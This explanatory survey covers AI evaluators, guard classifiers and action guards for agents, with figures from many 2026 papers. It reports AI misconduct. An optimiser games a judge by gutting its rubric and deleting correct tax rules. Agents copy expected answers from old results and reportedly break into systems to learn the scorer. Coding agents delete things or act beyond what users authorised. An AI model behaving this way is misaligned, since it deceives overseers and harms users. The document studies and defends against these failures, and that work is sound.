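Evaluators also guide training and automatic prompt-writing, where their scores steer thousands of attempts. A reward model, for example, gives high scores mostly to good answers, but also to some that only look good. Early in training, raising the score usually improves the answers. Later, the model being trained can raise its score more by producing answers the reward model overrates. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) cites 2023 work by Gao and colleagues in which the reward model's score kept rising while the true quality fell.

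Picking the highest-scoring of many answers carries a similar risk, because it relies on the evaluator being right about extreme scores. In Iyengar's data, the answer with the highest combined score from a group of evaluators was correct 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, but only about 43% of the time on GPQA. Accepting or rejecting answers with a single judge call did better on GPQA, at 46% to 49%.

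Wahi spent months running systems, mostly for reviewing contracts, in which one language model (the optimiser) repeatedly rewrote another's prompt to raise that model's score. In one loop, the model being tuned was a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The optimiser replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the scoring program filled in a 3 for everything. People's ratings happened to be close to 3, so the judge's average error against them fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder as its best version.

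Another optimiser picked up on a judge's tendency to give higher scores to explanations containing certain keywords. It told the agent to begin every explanation with them, which raised the pass rate for reasoning from 23% to 80% but did not make the agent better at finding problems in contracts. Wrong labels did more damage. A bug had marked a contract without required tax clauses as compliant, so the agent lost points for noticing the omission, and the optimiser deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's prompt.

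Some agents have also looked for the answers, which none of these cases required. In early tests, Wahi's agents found the expected answers in a folder of old results and copied them. They scored 47 out of 47 on one set of contracts. Without the folder, the same setup scored 68%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems during a July test seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

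### Checks that the judge can't overrule

Wahi first tried to improve the code-quality judge by rewriting its rubric four times, with stricter definitions and rules for known faults, but saw no improvement. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the reference ratings from 43% to 52%. That is only 5 more matches out of 54, and 3 more than with the original rubric.

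Wahi concludes that a judge should advise on changes, while fixed rules have the power to reject them. In the resulting design, called PROCTOR, four components share the work:

| Component | What it does | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Explains why cases failed | Write prompt text |
| Optimiser | Drafts a small change to the prompt | Run tests or apply the change |
| Teacher | Judges whether the draft is general and clear | Apply the change, or overrule a mechanical check |
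| Orchestrator | Runs the checks and tests, and applies approved changes | Apply a change that a check or the teacher has rejected |

All four are language models, but only the orchestrator has tools, so the others can't search for answers. Before the teacher sees a draft, ordinary code limits the number of edits and examples, checks for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirms that the prompt still produces output in the right format. These checks would have caught the empty rubric. If a draft passes and the teacher approves it, the orchestrator applies it and reruns the training cases. It reverses the change if the pass rate has dropped.

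The design also sets aside some cases that the critic, optimiser and teacher never see. The orchestrator reports only the overall pass rate on these held-out cases, because details of the failures would let the optimiser tailor the prompt to them. If the training score rises and the held-out score doesn't, the optimiser has probably fitted the prompt to the training cases. On Wahi's largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 on 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this good evidence that the improvement was general, but 10.5 points is two cases, and repeating the same test could change the result by one case.

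Every set of tests also includes a "canary", a case that no honest agent can pass. The idea came from a mistake in one contract test, which required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Only the agents that had copied the answers passed it. A perfect score now triggers an investigation, however the agent cheated.

Wahi counts 13 changes or results that the checks rejected over roughly 50 rounds of optimisation. Six were drops in the pass rate, including one from 89% to 33%. The 13 also include the empty rubric, although Wahi says elsewhere that only a human review caught it. Wahi didn't run the same loops without the checks, so the count can't show how much the checks improved the final prompts.

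The teacher is still a language model and can be wrong. When it rejects a draft, the optimiser receives its objections and may learn to pass the teacher's review without improving the prompt. The fixed rules need testing too, because the automatic score of 3 and the wrong tax label both came from ordinary code and misled the optimiser at least as badly as any judge did.

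## Guard models that read prompts and answers

In Wahi's design, fixed rules could reject a change that a judge had approved. Similarly, in a live conversation, a guard model can stop an answer that an evaluator would pass. Its developers have to decide how many harmless requests they are willing to block to catch a harmful one.

### From a policy to a verdict

Developers of a guard model start with a policy, usually a list of prohibited categories. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 13, including privacy violation, fraud and unqualified professional advice. Developers then need examples of prohibited and acceptable text. People can label real conversations, or a language model can write synthetic examples. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes guards trained on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language. Under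 these rules, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Synthetic examples are quick to produce for a new category, but they may not match what people actually ask.

Most guards turn the text into a probability of violation. When a language model acts as the guard, this can be the probability it gives to "unsafe" as the next word. Software flags the text if the probability is above a threshold. Suppose an employee asks the purchasing assistant how to split an order so that each part stays below the approval limit, and the guard gives a 0.7 probability of fraud. The software would flag the question at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. The employee may be trying to evade the rule, or may be an auditor trying to detect evasion.

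Developers often choose the threshold by deciding how many refusals they can tolerate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several Anthropic guards so that each would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

The operator also chooses what happens after the guard flags text. The software can block the text, warn the user, rewrite the text or pass the request to another model. Rewriting can change what the user asked. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) mask the words that contribute most to a guard's verdict and have a model fill the gaps. For example, this turned "Describe the best ways to cause the end of the world" into a request about how to understand the concept of the universe. On average, a second guard accepted 60.7% of the prompts after rewriting, but a rewritten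 prompt can pass that test without preserving the user's question.

### Precision, recall and rare violations

Precision is the share of flagged items that really are prohibited. Recall is the share of prohibited items that the guard flags, which equals 1 minus its false negative rate. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the guard that checked 1,000 purchase orders in the earlier example, precision is 16/65 = 25%, recall is 16/20 = 80%, and F1 is 38%. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high.

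A guard model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often violations occur. If it gives each of 100 prompts a 0.8 probability of violation, about 80 of them are violations. Expected calibration error, a common measure, groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its verdicts that were right.

Precision depends on how common violations are, as well as on the guard. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a guard catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 0.5% of harmless ones. For a million requests, the approximate results are:

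| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 5,000 | 5,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 994,900 | 994,905 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,095 flags are correct, a precision of about 2%, and the F1 is about 4%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the same guard would have a precision of 99.5% and an F1 of 97%. A benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how often the guard is right to block a user.

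For half of its flags to be correct without catching fewer harmful requests, the guard would have to flag only about 1 in 10,500 harmless requests, about one-fiftieth of the previous rate. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful requests through. Because most of the guard's flags are wrong, an operator shouldn't treat a flag as proof of bad intent, and blocking one answer is easier to justify than closing an account. False alarms can also accumulate, even at a low rate, when an agent makes hundreds of calls in one task.

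### Language models and small encoders as guards

Meta's Llama Guard, from 2023, set the pattern for many later guards. It is a language model fine-tuned to classify a prompt or an answer under a list of risks. Qwen3Guard uses the same approach but adds a "controversial" label between "safe" and "unsafe", for text that some policies allow and others don't. A service for children could then block text with this label, while a newspaper archive using the same guard could allow it.

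Writing out even a short verdict takes time. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using an encoder, a model that reads a whole text at once and doesn't generate any. The input contains the labels as well as the text, and the model scores every label in a single pass. The labels include safe or unsafe, 14 harm categories, and whether an answer is a refusal. The software flags a text if the model marks it unsafe or assigns it any harm category.

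GLiGuard has 0.3 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for the largest Qwen3Guard. On a 64-token input, GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds and Qwen3Guard took 426. On 1,024 tokens, they took 73 and 486. The difference comes from output length as well as size. ShieldGemma, a Google guard with 27 billion parameters, took only 85 milliseconds on the short input because it writes a single word, "Yes" or "No".

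GLiGuard's average F1 on five sets of prompts was 87.7, compared with 88.7 for Qwen3Guard and 89.4 for the best guard. It came second on four sets of answers, with an average of 82.7, but that rank depends on one benchmark, SafeRLHF, where it beat every other guard by at least 14 points. Its average on the other three was 82.1, while Qwen3Guard and WildGuard both averaged above 88. GLiGuard did especially badly on answers from XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, scoring 74.3 compared with WildGuard's 94.7. Zaratiana and colleagues, who developed GLiGuard, list its sensitivity to harmless trigger words as something to fix. It looks like a good choice for a fast first check, but not for the final decision on borderline text.

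The extra harm-category rule raised the guard's F1 by 4.3 points on a set of plainly harmful prompts but lowered it by 4.0 points on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, where more prompts are borderline.

### Guards that read the policy at run time

When a policy changes, developers usually have to relabel examples and retrain the guard. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models from October 2025, instead takes a policy that the operator writes into the prompt and reasons about how it applies before giving a verdict. If a company decides that its purchasing assistant may discuss approval limits with auditors, it can add that rule to the policy and use the updated version on the next request.

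GLiGuard also receives its labels at run time, but an operator can only combine tasks that GLiGuard learned in training. A guard that reasons can apply a rule it hasn't seen before, and its written reasoning may help a reviewer find an ambiguous rule. But if writing a short structured verdict makes Qwen3Guard several times slower than the much larger ShieldGemma, a guard that writes several paragraphs of reasoning first will take even longer. A reasoning guard is therefore better suited to labelling training data, or to reviewing the few cases that a faster guard has flagged, than to checking every message.

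### Guards that advise the main model

Blocking discards the whole answer, even if only part of the request was a problem. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guard that never blocks. Its model, GuardAdvisor, labels a prompt as harmful or harmless and explains why. If it flags a concern, the software adds the explanation to the prompt before the main model answers. For a factual question about reproductive health, the explanation included the question's educational purpose, and the main model gave a short factual answer where a stricter guard might have refused.

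The advice can also cover harmless prompts that models tend to handle badly, such as noisy text full of typing errors or a request for live data that the model can't access. With GPT-4o-mini as the main model, a judge preferred the advised answer on 63% of noisy prompts and the original on 34%. On prompts that tested honesty about the model's limits, it preferred the advised answer 69% of the time. Advice from GPT-4o worsened answers to noisy prompts more often than it improved them, so the gain depends on a good adviser.

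These were harmless prompts, so the results don't show whether advice stops the main model from answering a harmful one. Huang and colleagues say their method maintains safety while reducing unnecessary refusals, but the direct evidence for fewer refusals is two worked examples. GuardAdvisor also classified only 86% of harmful prompts correctly, compared with 95% of harmless ones. An adviser seems a sensible choice where a bad answer would be embarrassing, but the operator needs something the main model can't ignore where a bad answer would be dangerous.

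Average response time rose only slightly, by 2% to 3% when 1 prompt in 1,000 was harmful and by 8% to 10% when 1 in 10 was.

Training GuardAdvisor involved the same trade-off as setting a threshold. After ordinary fine-tuning, it recognised 98% of harmful prompts but only 69% of harmless ones. Reinforcement learning with a wider and better balanced set of prompts raised the share of harmless prompts it recognised to 95%, but lowered the share of harmful ones to 86%.

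### A comparison of guards from September 2026

Lek and colleagues compared 13 guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on six sets of labelled prompts and answers. They also used PHTest, which consists of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". The table shows eight of the guards:

| Guard | Parameters (billions) | Average F1 | Harmless PHTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
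| LLaDA-Guard | 8 | 84.9 | 12.1% |
| WildGuard | 7 | 84.8 | 23.0% |
| NemoGuard | 8 | 83.2 | 19.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 | 82.8 | 19.8% |
| Granite Guardian | 5 | 82.3 | 26.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | 78.1 | 5.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 75.8 | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 27 | 35.7 | 2.0% |

The top four guard models score within about two points of each other on F1, which is too small a difference to choose between them. They differ much more in how many harmless prompts they flag, and WildGuard flags nearly twice as many as LLaDA-Guard. The test prompts were designed to cause false alarms, so the models would flag a far smaller share of harmless prompts in ordinary traffic.

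The leaders also differ in calibration. The gap between confidence and accuracy averaged about 9 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard (an expected calibration error of 0.0875) and 14 for Qwen3Guard (0.1384). Qwen3Guard also made more mistakes with over 90% confidence.

Lek and colleagues attribute the difference to how the guards reach a verdict. Most guards learn to predict a label from the text, and they can learn shortcuts from a few words. Some guards' probability of "unsafe" jumped when the phrase "credit card details" appeared, even if the details belonged to a fictional character. LLaDA-Guard reverses the question and estimates how probable the text would be under each label:

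score = log *p*(text | unsafe) − log *p*(text | safe)

If harmful and harmless texts are equally common, a score above zero means the text is probably unsafe. To estimate the two probabilities, the model hides some of the words and tries to reconstruct them, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. Every hidden word contributes to the score, so a single phrase has less influence. LLaDA-Guard repeats this with three random selections of words per label, for a total of six reconstructions per text.

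The ranking is tentative. The researchers designed the winning model, and it leads WildGuard by less than 0.1 points. They also applied a threshold of 0.5 to every guard. On a measure that averages over all thresholds, Qwen3Guard came first with 94.1 and LLaDA-Guard scored 92.7, so a team that tunes the threshold on its own traffic could do as well or better with Qwen3Guard. ShieldGemma's F1 of 35.7 is also partly due to the threshold, since at 0.5 it flags very little, whether harmful or harmless.

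Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Zaratiana and colleagues report an F1 of 64.2 for WildGuard on SafeRLHF, while Lek and colleagues report 92.4. Yet WildGuard's scores on the other two sets of answers that both papers use are nearly identical. The two teams probably used different versions or samples of SafeRLHF.

### Harm that only a specialist would notice

General benchmarks contain few requests whose danger is hard to recognize without professional knowledge. One example from Choi and colleagues is a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, so the request is about misleading investors or lenders.

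Choi and colleagues collected 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law, mostly with software but with a final check by people. GPT-4o wrote harmful and harmless prompts about them, and other models wrote the answers. Three language models from different developers then assigned each item to a category, and the researchers kept it only if at least two agreed on the exact category. With this data and a larger set of general conversations, they trained a guard called ExpGuard. Its F1 scores on their own specialist test and on public benchmarks were:

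| Test | ExpGuard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist prompts | 93.3 | 84.4 |
| Specialist answers | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| Public benchmarks, prompts | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Public benchmarks, answers | 78.5 | 78.8 |

When the researchers removed the specialist data from training, the score on specialist prompts fell to 85.3, close to WildGuard's. That data therefore seems to explain nearly all of the gain on prompts. The score on answers fell only to 92.0, so the advantage there must come mostly from other differences between the guards.

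The specialist test favours ExpGuard because the test questions came from the same process as ExpGuard's training data. Staff with banking experience checked the finance labels and nearly always agreed with the three models, with a kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for answers. Nobody with medical or legal expertise checked the labels in those fields. Some labels are also debatable. For example, a question about arbitrage betting is labelled harmful, although according to the accompanying explanation such betting isn't always illegal. A high F1 means that the guard's judgements closely match the policy behind the labels, but a bank or law firm may want a different policy.

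Older moderation services did very badly on the specialist prompts. OpenAI's Moderation API had an F1 of 0.5, probably because it checks for openly abusive, sexual or violent language, which these requests don't contain. A company that relies on such a service shouldn't assume it also screens professional advice.

### Anthropic's two-stage guard

The first generation of guards in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one model to read the prompt and another to read the answer. A prototype refused too many harmless requests, but an updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38%. Anthropic reports that this generation cut the success rate of attacks in its tests from 86% to 4.4% and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

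A guard that reads only the answer can miss its meaning, since "Use twice that amount" could refer to sugar or to poison. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It checks the answer in batches as the main model writes and can stop the model partway through. But it cost 50% more to run than the two separate guards.

To reduce the cost, they placed a smaller guard in front of it. This is a cascade like the ones that choose between main models, except that the first stage decides only whether the exchange needs a closer look. A false alarm at this stage costs some computing time but doesn't affect the user, so the threshold can be low. The small guard cost about a third as much per exchange as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the large guard costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

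1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units.

The small guard accounts for 77% of that, so further savings had to come from the first stage.

The final design replaces the small guard with a linear probe. The probe takes the activations that the main model has already produced while reading and writing, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. For a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard with 4 billion parameters. The probe's score is a running average over recent tokens, so one odd word is unlikely to trigger it. In production, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second-stage guard. The final verdict on those exchanges used a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. The combination did better than either alone because the two tended to make different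 mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the four designs. A serious failure in this table means that a tester got detailed answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions:

| Design | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Production requests refused | Serious failures found | Attempts by testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
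| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small guard, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final design saves a lot of computation. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

In the newer paper, the final design refused 0.05% of requests, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by a guard of the first-generation type. Anthropic describes the final rate as an 87% drop, but that compares it with the 0.38% from 2025, which is not a like-for-like comparison. The final design also refused more requests than the two designs before it. The probe may be the reason, since it flagged more harmless scientific questions than the other guards did.

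The 0.05% rate includes both correct and mistaken refusals, although Anthropic's article calls it a rate on harmless queries. It amounts to 500 refusals per million requests. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, as in the earlier example, at most 100 of those 500 refusals could be correct.

The final guard's single failure in 198,000 attempts is limited evidence that it is harder to defeat than the first design. At the first design's failure rate, testers would expect about 3.7 failures in that many attempts, and they would see one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The designs also protected different main models. Together, the three newer designs had 8 failures in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the first design's rate, which is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps.

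Other developers use similar cascades. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tests a version with two probe thresholds. If these were 0.2 and 0.9, for example, the probe would allow anything scoring below 0.2 and flag anything above 0.9, and a language model would decide the rest. A badly calibrated probe would undermine the cascade, because its confident mistakes would never reach the language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has a two-stage biology filter whose first stage checks only whether the text is about biology.

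### What happens after a flag on Claude Fable 5

When one of Anthropic's guard classifiers flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system can pass the request to a less capable Opus model instead of refusing it, which Anthropic calls a fallback. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists four areas that can trigger a fallback: offensive cybersecurity, much of biology with possible harmful uses, attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs, and a few tasks in developing advanced language models. Opus 5 answers the biology requests, and Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity ones.

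The user sees a notice and the name of the model that answered. ChatGPT users initially did not see this information when OpenAI's router switched models. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back to Fable 5, which may hand over again if the flagged request is still in the conversation. Users can turn the fallback off, and a flag then pauses the conversation instead.

The classifiers read everything that Fable 5 reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A user can therefore trigger a fallback with a document they haven't read. If the purchasing assistant ran on Fable 5, a supplier's safety data sheet for a cleaning chemical might trigger one. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's programming interface have to set up the fallback themselves. Otherwise, according to Anthropic, a blocked request returns the usual success code, with "refusal" as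 the reason for stopping. A program that checks only for errors could treat the refusal as a finished answer.

Fable 5's guards flagged far more than the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured on an earlier model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its general index before launch, Opus answered in place of Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. Artificial Analysis counted those answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI published one score that included the fallback answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure, and found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. A benchmark score for Fable 5 can therefore depend on its guards and on Opus as well as on Fable 5 itself.

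*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. In August 2026, after rewriting the constitution with expert advice and retraining the classifier, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results should now usually get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and drug design often still don't. Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research.

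Anthropic tells users to expect frequent fallbacks in cybersecurity, even though Fable 5 can help with routine security work. Anthropic's billing rules also reflect how much it trusts each classifier. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests that are blocked before the answer starts. It does charge for biology requests blocked at that point, even harmless ones, because it considers false positives relatively rare in biology and wants to discourage coordinated attacks.

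The newer Opus models also have guards, but Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says these guards affect only a narrow set of higher-risk requests.

### Safety claims that depend on guards

By Anthropic's own assessment, Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so the company can't argue that the model is safe because it knows too little biology. Anthropic had previously given models of this class only to a small number of vetted partners. Its safety case for a general release therefore depends partly on the classifiers, and doesn't cover the same model without them.

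OpenAI has a similar problem with cybersecurity. In September 2026 it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" cyber level of its safety framework, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Astra's safeguards include cyber classifiers, but the UK AI Security Institute tested the model with them switched off, TNW reported that month. Such tests help show what the main model can do, but measuring the risk from the product most people use requires testing with the classifiers on, at the product's thresholds.

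Determined users sometimes evade guards, so the main model's training to refuse harmful requests still matters. A guard can also get weaker when its developers try to make it less annoying. Anthropic gave a figure for how much its August update reduced biology fallbacks, but for harmful requests it said only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger". To judge whether the update made Fable 5 less safe, outsiders would need to know the share of harmful requests the classifier missed before and after it.

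## Guards that check actions before they run

The guards on Fable 5 check text for dangerous subjects. An agent can do harm that involves no dangerous subject, such as deleting the wrong folder, so its harness also needs a guard that checks actions before they run.

### The same deletion in two tasks

Suppose a coding agent proposes to delete a folder called "old-reports". In one task, the user wrote, "Delete old-reports, we've archived it." In another, the user wrote, "Free up some disk space," and the agent picked the folder itself. The command is the same in both tasks, so a guard can distinguish them only if its input includes what the user authorised.

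The guard also needs information about the state of the environment and the agent's earlier actions. Even in the first task, the deletion would be a mistake if a colleague had saved a new report in the folder after the archiving. In the second task, the deletion would be harmless if the agent had created the folder ten minutes earlier for its own temporary files.

Agents sometimes overstep on ordinary tasks. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests that did not require actions such as deleting unrelated files. When the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do, Claude Code never went beyond it. Without that statement, it overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the rates were substantially lower for OpenHands, an agent framework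 that asks before continuing. *SNARE* (2026) found unauthorised extra actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks across combinations of four agents and five models. It builds tasks to provoke this behaviour, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

Authorisation is harder to recognise when the user leaves out details. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice. The agent has to look up her account number, so a tool result influences the transfer even though the user authorised it. Some guards measure such influence to catch planted instructions (prompt injections). In 24 matched cases, moving a required value from the user's message to a legitimate tool result changed the guards' scores more, on average, than making the action unauthorised did. A guard that relies on influence could therefore block the payment to Alice.

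### From a proposed call to a verdict

The guard checks each tool call after the harness parses it and before the harness runs it. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), the guard receives the user's task, the service in use, the earlier steps, the proposed call and sometimes stored information about the user. It then allows the call, refers it to a person or refuses it. It refers a call when the action may be reasonable but a safety-critical detail is missing, when the chain of authorisation is unclear, or when the effect is large and irreversible. For the user who wanted disk space, this guard should refer the deletion of old-reports to a person.

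An agent can continue its task after a guard blocks an action. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a guard for agents that operate a computer through its interface. It blocks actions that are unsafe or unrelated to the request and explains why, and the agent can then propose up to two alternatives. The guard in *StepGuard* (2026) also tells the agent to reconsider, but keeps its reasoning hidden. This guard sometimes blocked legitimate calls because a tool sounded sensitive, and it missed some workflows in which only the combination of several steps was harmful.

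If an agent keeps proposing blocked actions, the harness can stop the run or hand control to a person.

### Rules, sandboxes and models

A harness can control actions in several ways. A fixed permission rule matches a tool name, a command or a file path. A sandbox limits what a command can reach once it runs, for example by allowing changes in only one folder. A model-based check reads the proposed action in context and judges whether it should run.

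| Control | Failures it can prevent | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Commands, tools and paths that are never acceptable | Actions that are right in one task and wrong in another, or commands in a form the rule doesn't match |
| Sandbox | Damage outside the permitted folders, and connections to hosts that aren't permitted | Damage inside the permitted folders |
| Model-based check | Actions the user didn't authorise, including kinds that nobody wrote a rule for | Anything the model misjudges |

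A rule against deleting folders would block the deletion of old-reports in both tasks. A sandbox that lets the agent change the project would allow it in both. Only the model-based check could allow the deletion in one task and block it in the other, though it might get either decision wrong.

Built-in controls can't enforce most of the security rules that developers write. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, studied 481 public CLAUDE.md files, which contain standing instructions for Claude Code. A language model identified 870 security rules in them, and only about 4% to 16% had a matching built-in control, depending on how closely the control had to fit. These percentages cover only the rules that were extracted, and the extraction method found about two-thirds of the eligible rules in files that a person read in full. A deny rule can block the exact command in "Do not run rails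 credentials", but no built-in control can read a commit to enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens". A team could enforce more of these rules by adding code, such as a secret scanner. Yan points out that rules with and without a matching control look the same in the file, and developers get no feedback on whether anything enforces them.

Fixed rules are still the best choice for actions that are never acceptable. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push", its guard model treats this as a boundary. But Anthropic warns in its documentation that the guard rereads the boundary from the conversation at each check, so compacting the conversation can remove it. A deny rule stays in force after compaction. Sandboxes also set firm limits, but Anthropic's engineers describe them as high-maintenance because developers have to configure each new capability.

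### Where agents fail on Guardian Agent Bench

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on tool calls in 580 scenarios from areas such as email, customer service and finance. In 182 of them, a tool returned problematic output, such as incomplete data or a planted instruction. A run succeeded only if both the final answer and the sequence of tool calls were correct.

The researchers tried six models in three agent frameworks, including one from Vectara, where most of them work. Claude Opus 4.5 in Vectara's framework did best, with an average score of 74.8. Changing the framework moved each model's average by less than 4 points. The table shows how the models failed in one of the frameworks, LlamaIndex:

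| Model | Average score | Missing call | Repeated call | Wrong tool | Wrong or missing inputs | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7 | 45.8% | 22.3% | 15.3% | 15.4% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.3 | 52.1% | 20.5% | 13.7% | 11.5% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 70.8 | 57.2% | 21.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.8 | 39.6% | 28.7% | 14.6% | 12.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.1 | 55.4% | 22.2% | 13.1% | 8.2% | 1.1% |
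| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2 | 38.8% | 29.5% | 23.6% | 4.8% | 3.3% |

The most common failure for every model was leaving out a necessary call, such as checking the calendar for conflicts before creating an event. Naik and colleagues conclude that stronger models leave out calls while weaker ones pick the wrong tool or repeat themselves. GPT-OSS-120B is an exception, with one of the lowest scores but almost as many left-out calls as GPT-5.2 Pro. Models scored much lower on longer tasks, with Claude Opus 4.5 averaging 82.3 on tasks that needed one step and 51.2 on those that needed seven.

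The guards checked each proposed call for invalid inputs, for a required tool that the agent had skipped, and for redundancy or irrelevance. If they found a problem, the agent received feedback and could retry twice before the guards blocked the call and alerted a person. The guards raised the average score by 2.8 to 7.7 points, depending on the model. Safety instructions in the system prompt helped every model less, changing its average score by −0.3 to +5.5 points. The three checks ran together, so the results don't show which of them helped most.

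With Claude Opus 4.5 in LlamaIndex, the guards turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and wrongly blocked 2 of 429 correct runs. The benefit outweighs the harm, although four-fifths of the failures remained. Naik and colleagues do not report a rerun without the guards, so a second attempt alone might have fixed some of the 30 failures.

The study's main weakness is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the scenarios, acted as the guard and judged the results. Its feedback may have steered agents towards whatever it would later mark as correct, and when judging, it may have missed mistakes it had made as the guard. People approved every scenario and agreed with the judge on 56 of 60 sampled cases, but a judge from another developer would have made the gains more convincing. These guards also did much of an evaluator's work, such as checking for skipped calls. That check can improve a calendar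 booking, but it doesn't show whether the user authorised a deletion.

### What Claude Code's guard reads

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a guard model, which mainly checks whether the user has authorised an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code) and it set out to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

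Fixed rules apply first. The harness then lets the agent read files and edit most files inside the project without review, because users can inspect those edits through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the guard. Auto mode suspends any user rule that would allow arbitrary code to run, since the most dangerous commands would otherwise never reach the guard.

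The guard reads the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the CLAUDE.md file. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which could lead it to approve a bad action, or tool results, which could contain prompt injections. In Anthropic's tests, adding both the explanations and the tool results made the guard worse at catching unauthorised actions. A version that read only tool calls caught the most, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

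Without tool results, the guard can lack facts it needs to judge an action. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the guard can't determine whether it came from a database or the agent made it up. The harness now supplies some facts. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, it checks the state of the repository and gives the guard the result.

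The guard has two stages. The first answers yes or no with a single token and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage rereads the same material and reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured these error rates:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Acceptable actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
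| 52 real actions that went beyond the request | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The set contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

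In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard identified the action as dangerous but accepted vague consent. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic's engineers tried changing the prompt, but each change made the guard worse overall. According to the current documentation, an approval has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous.

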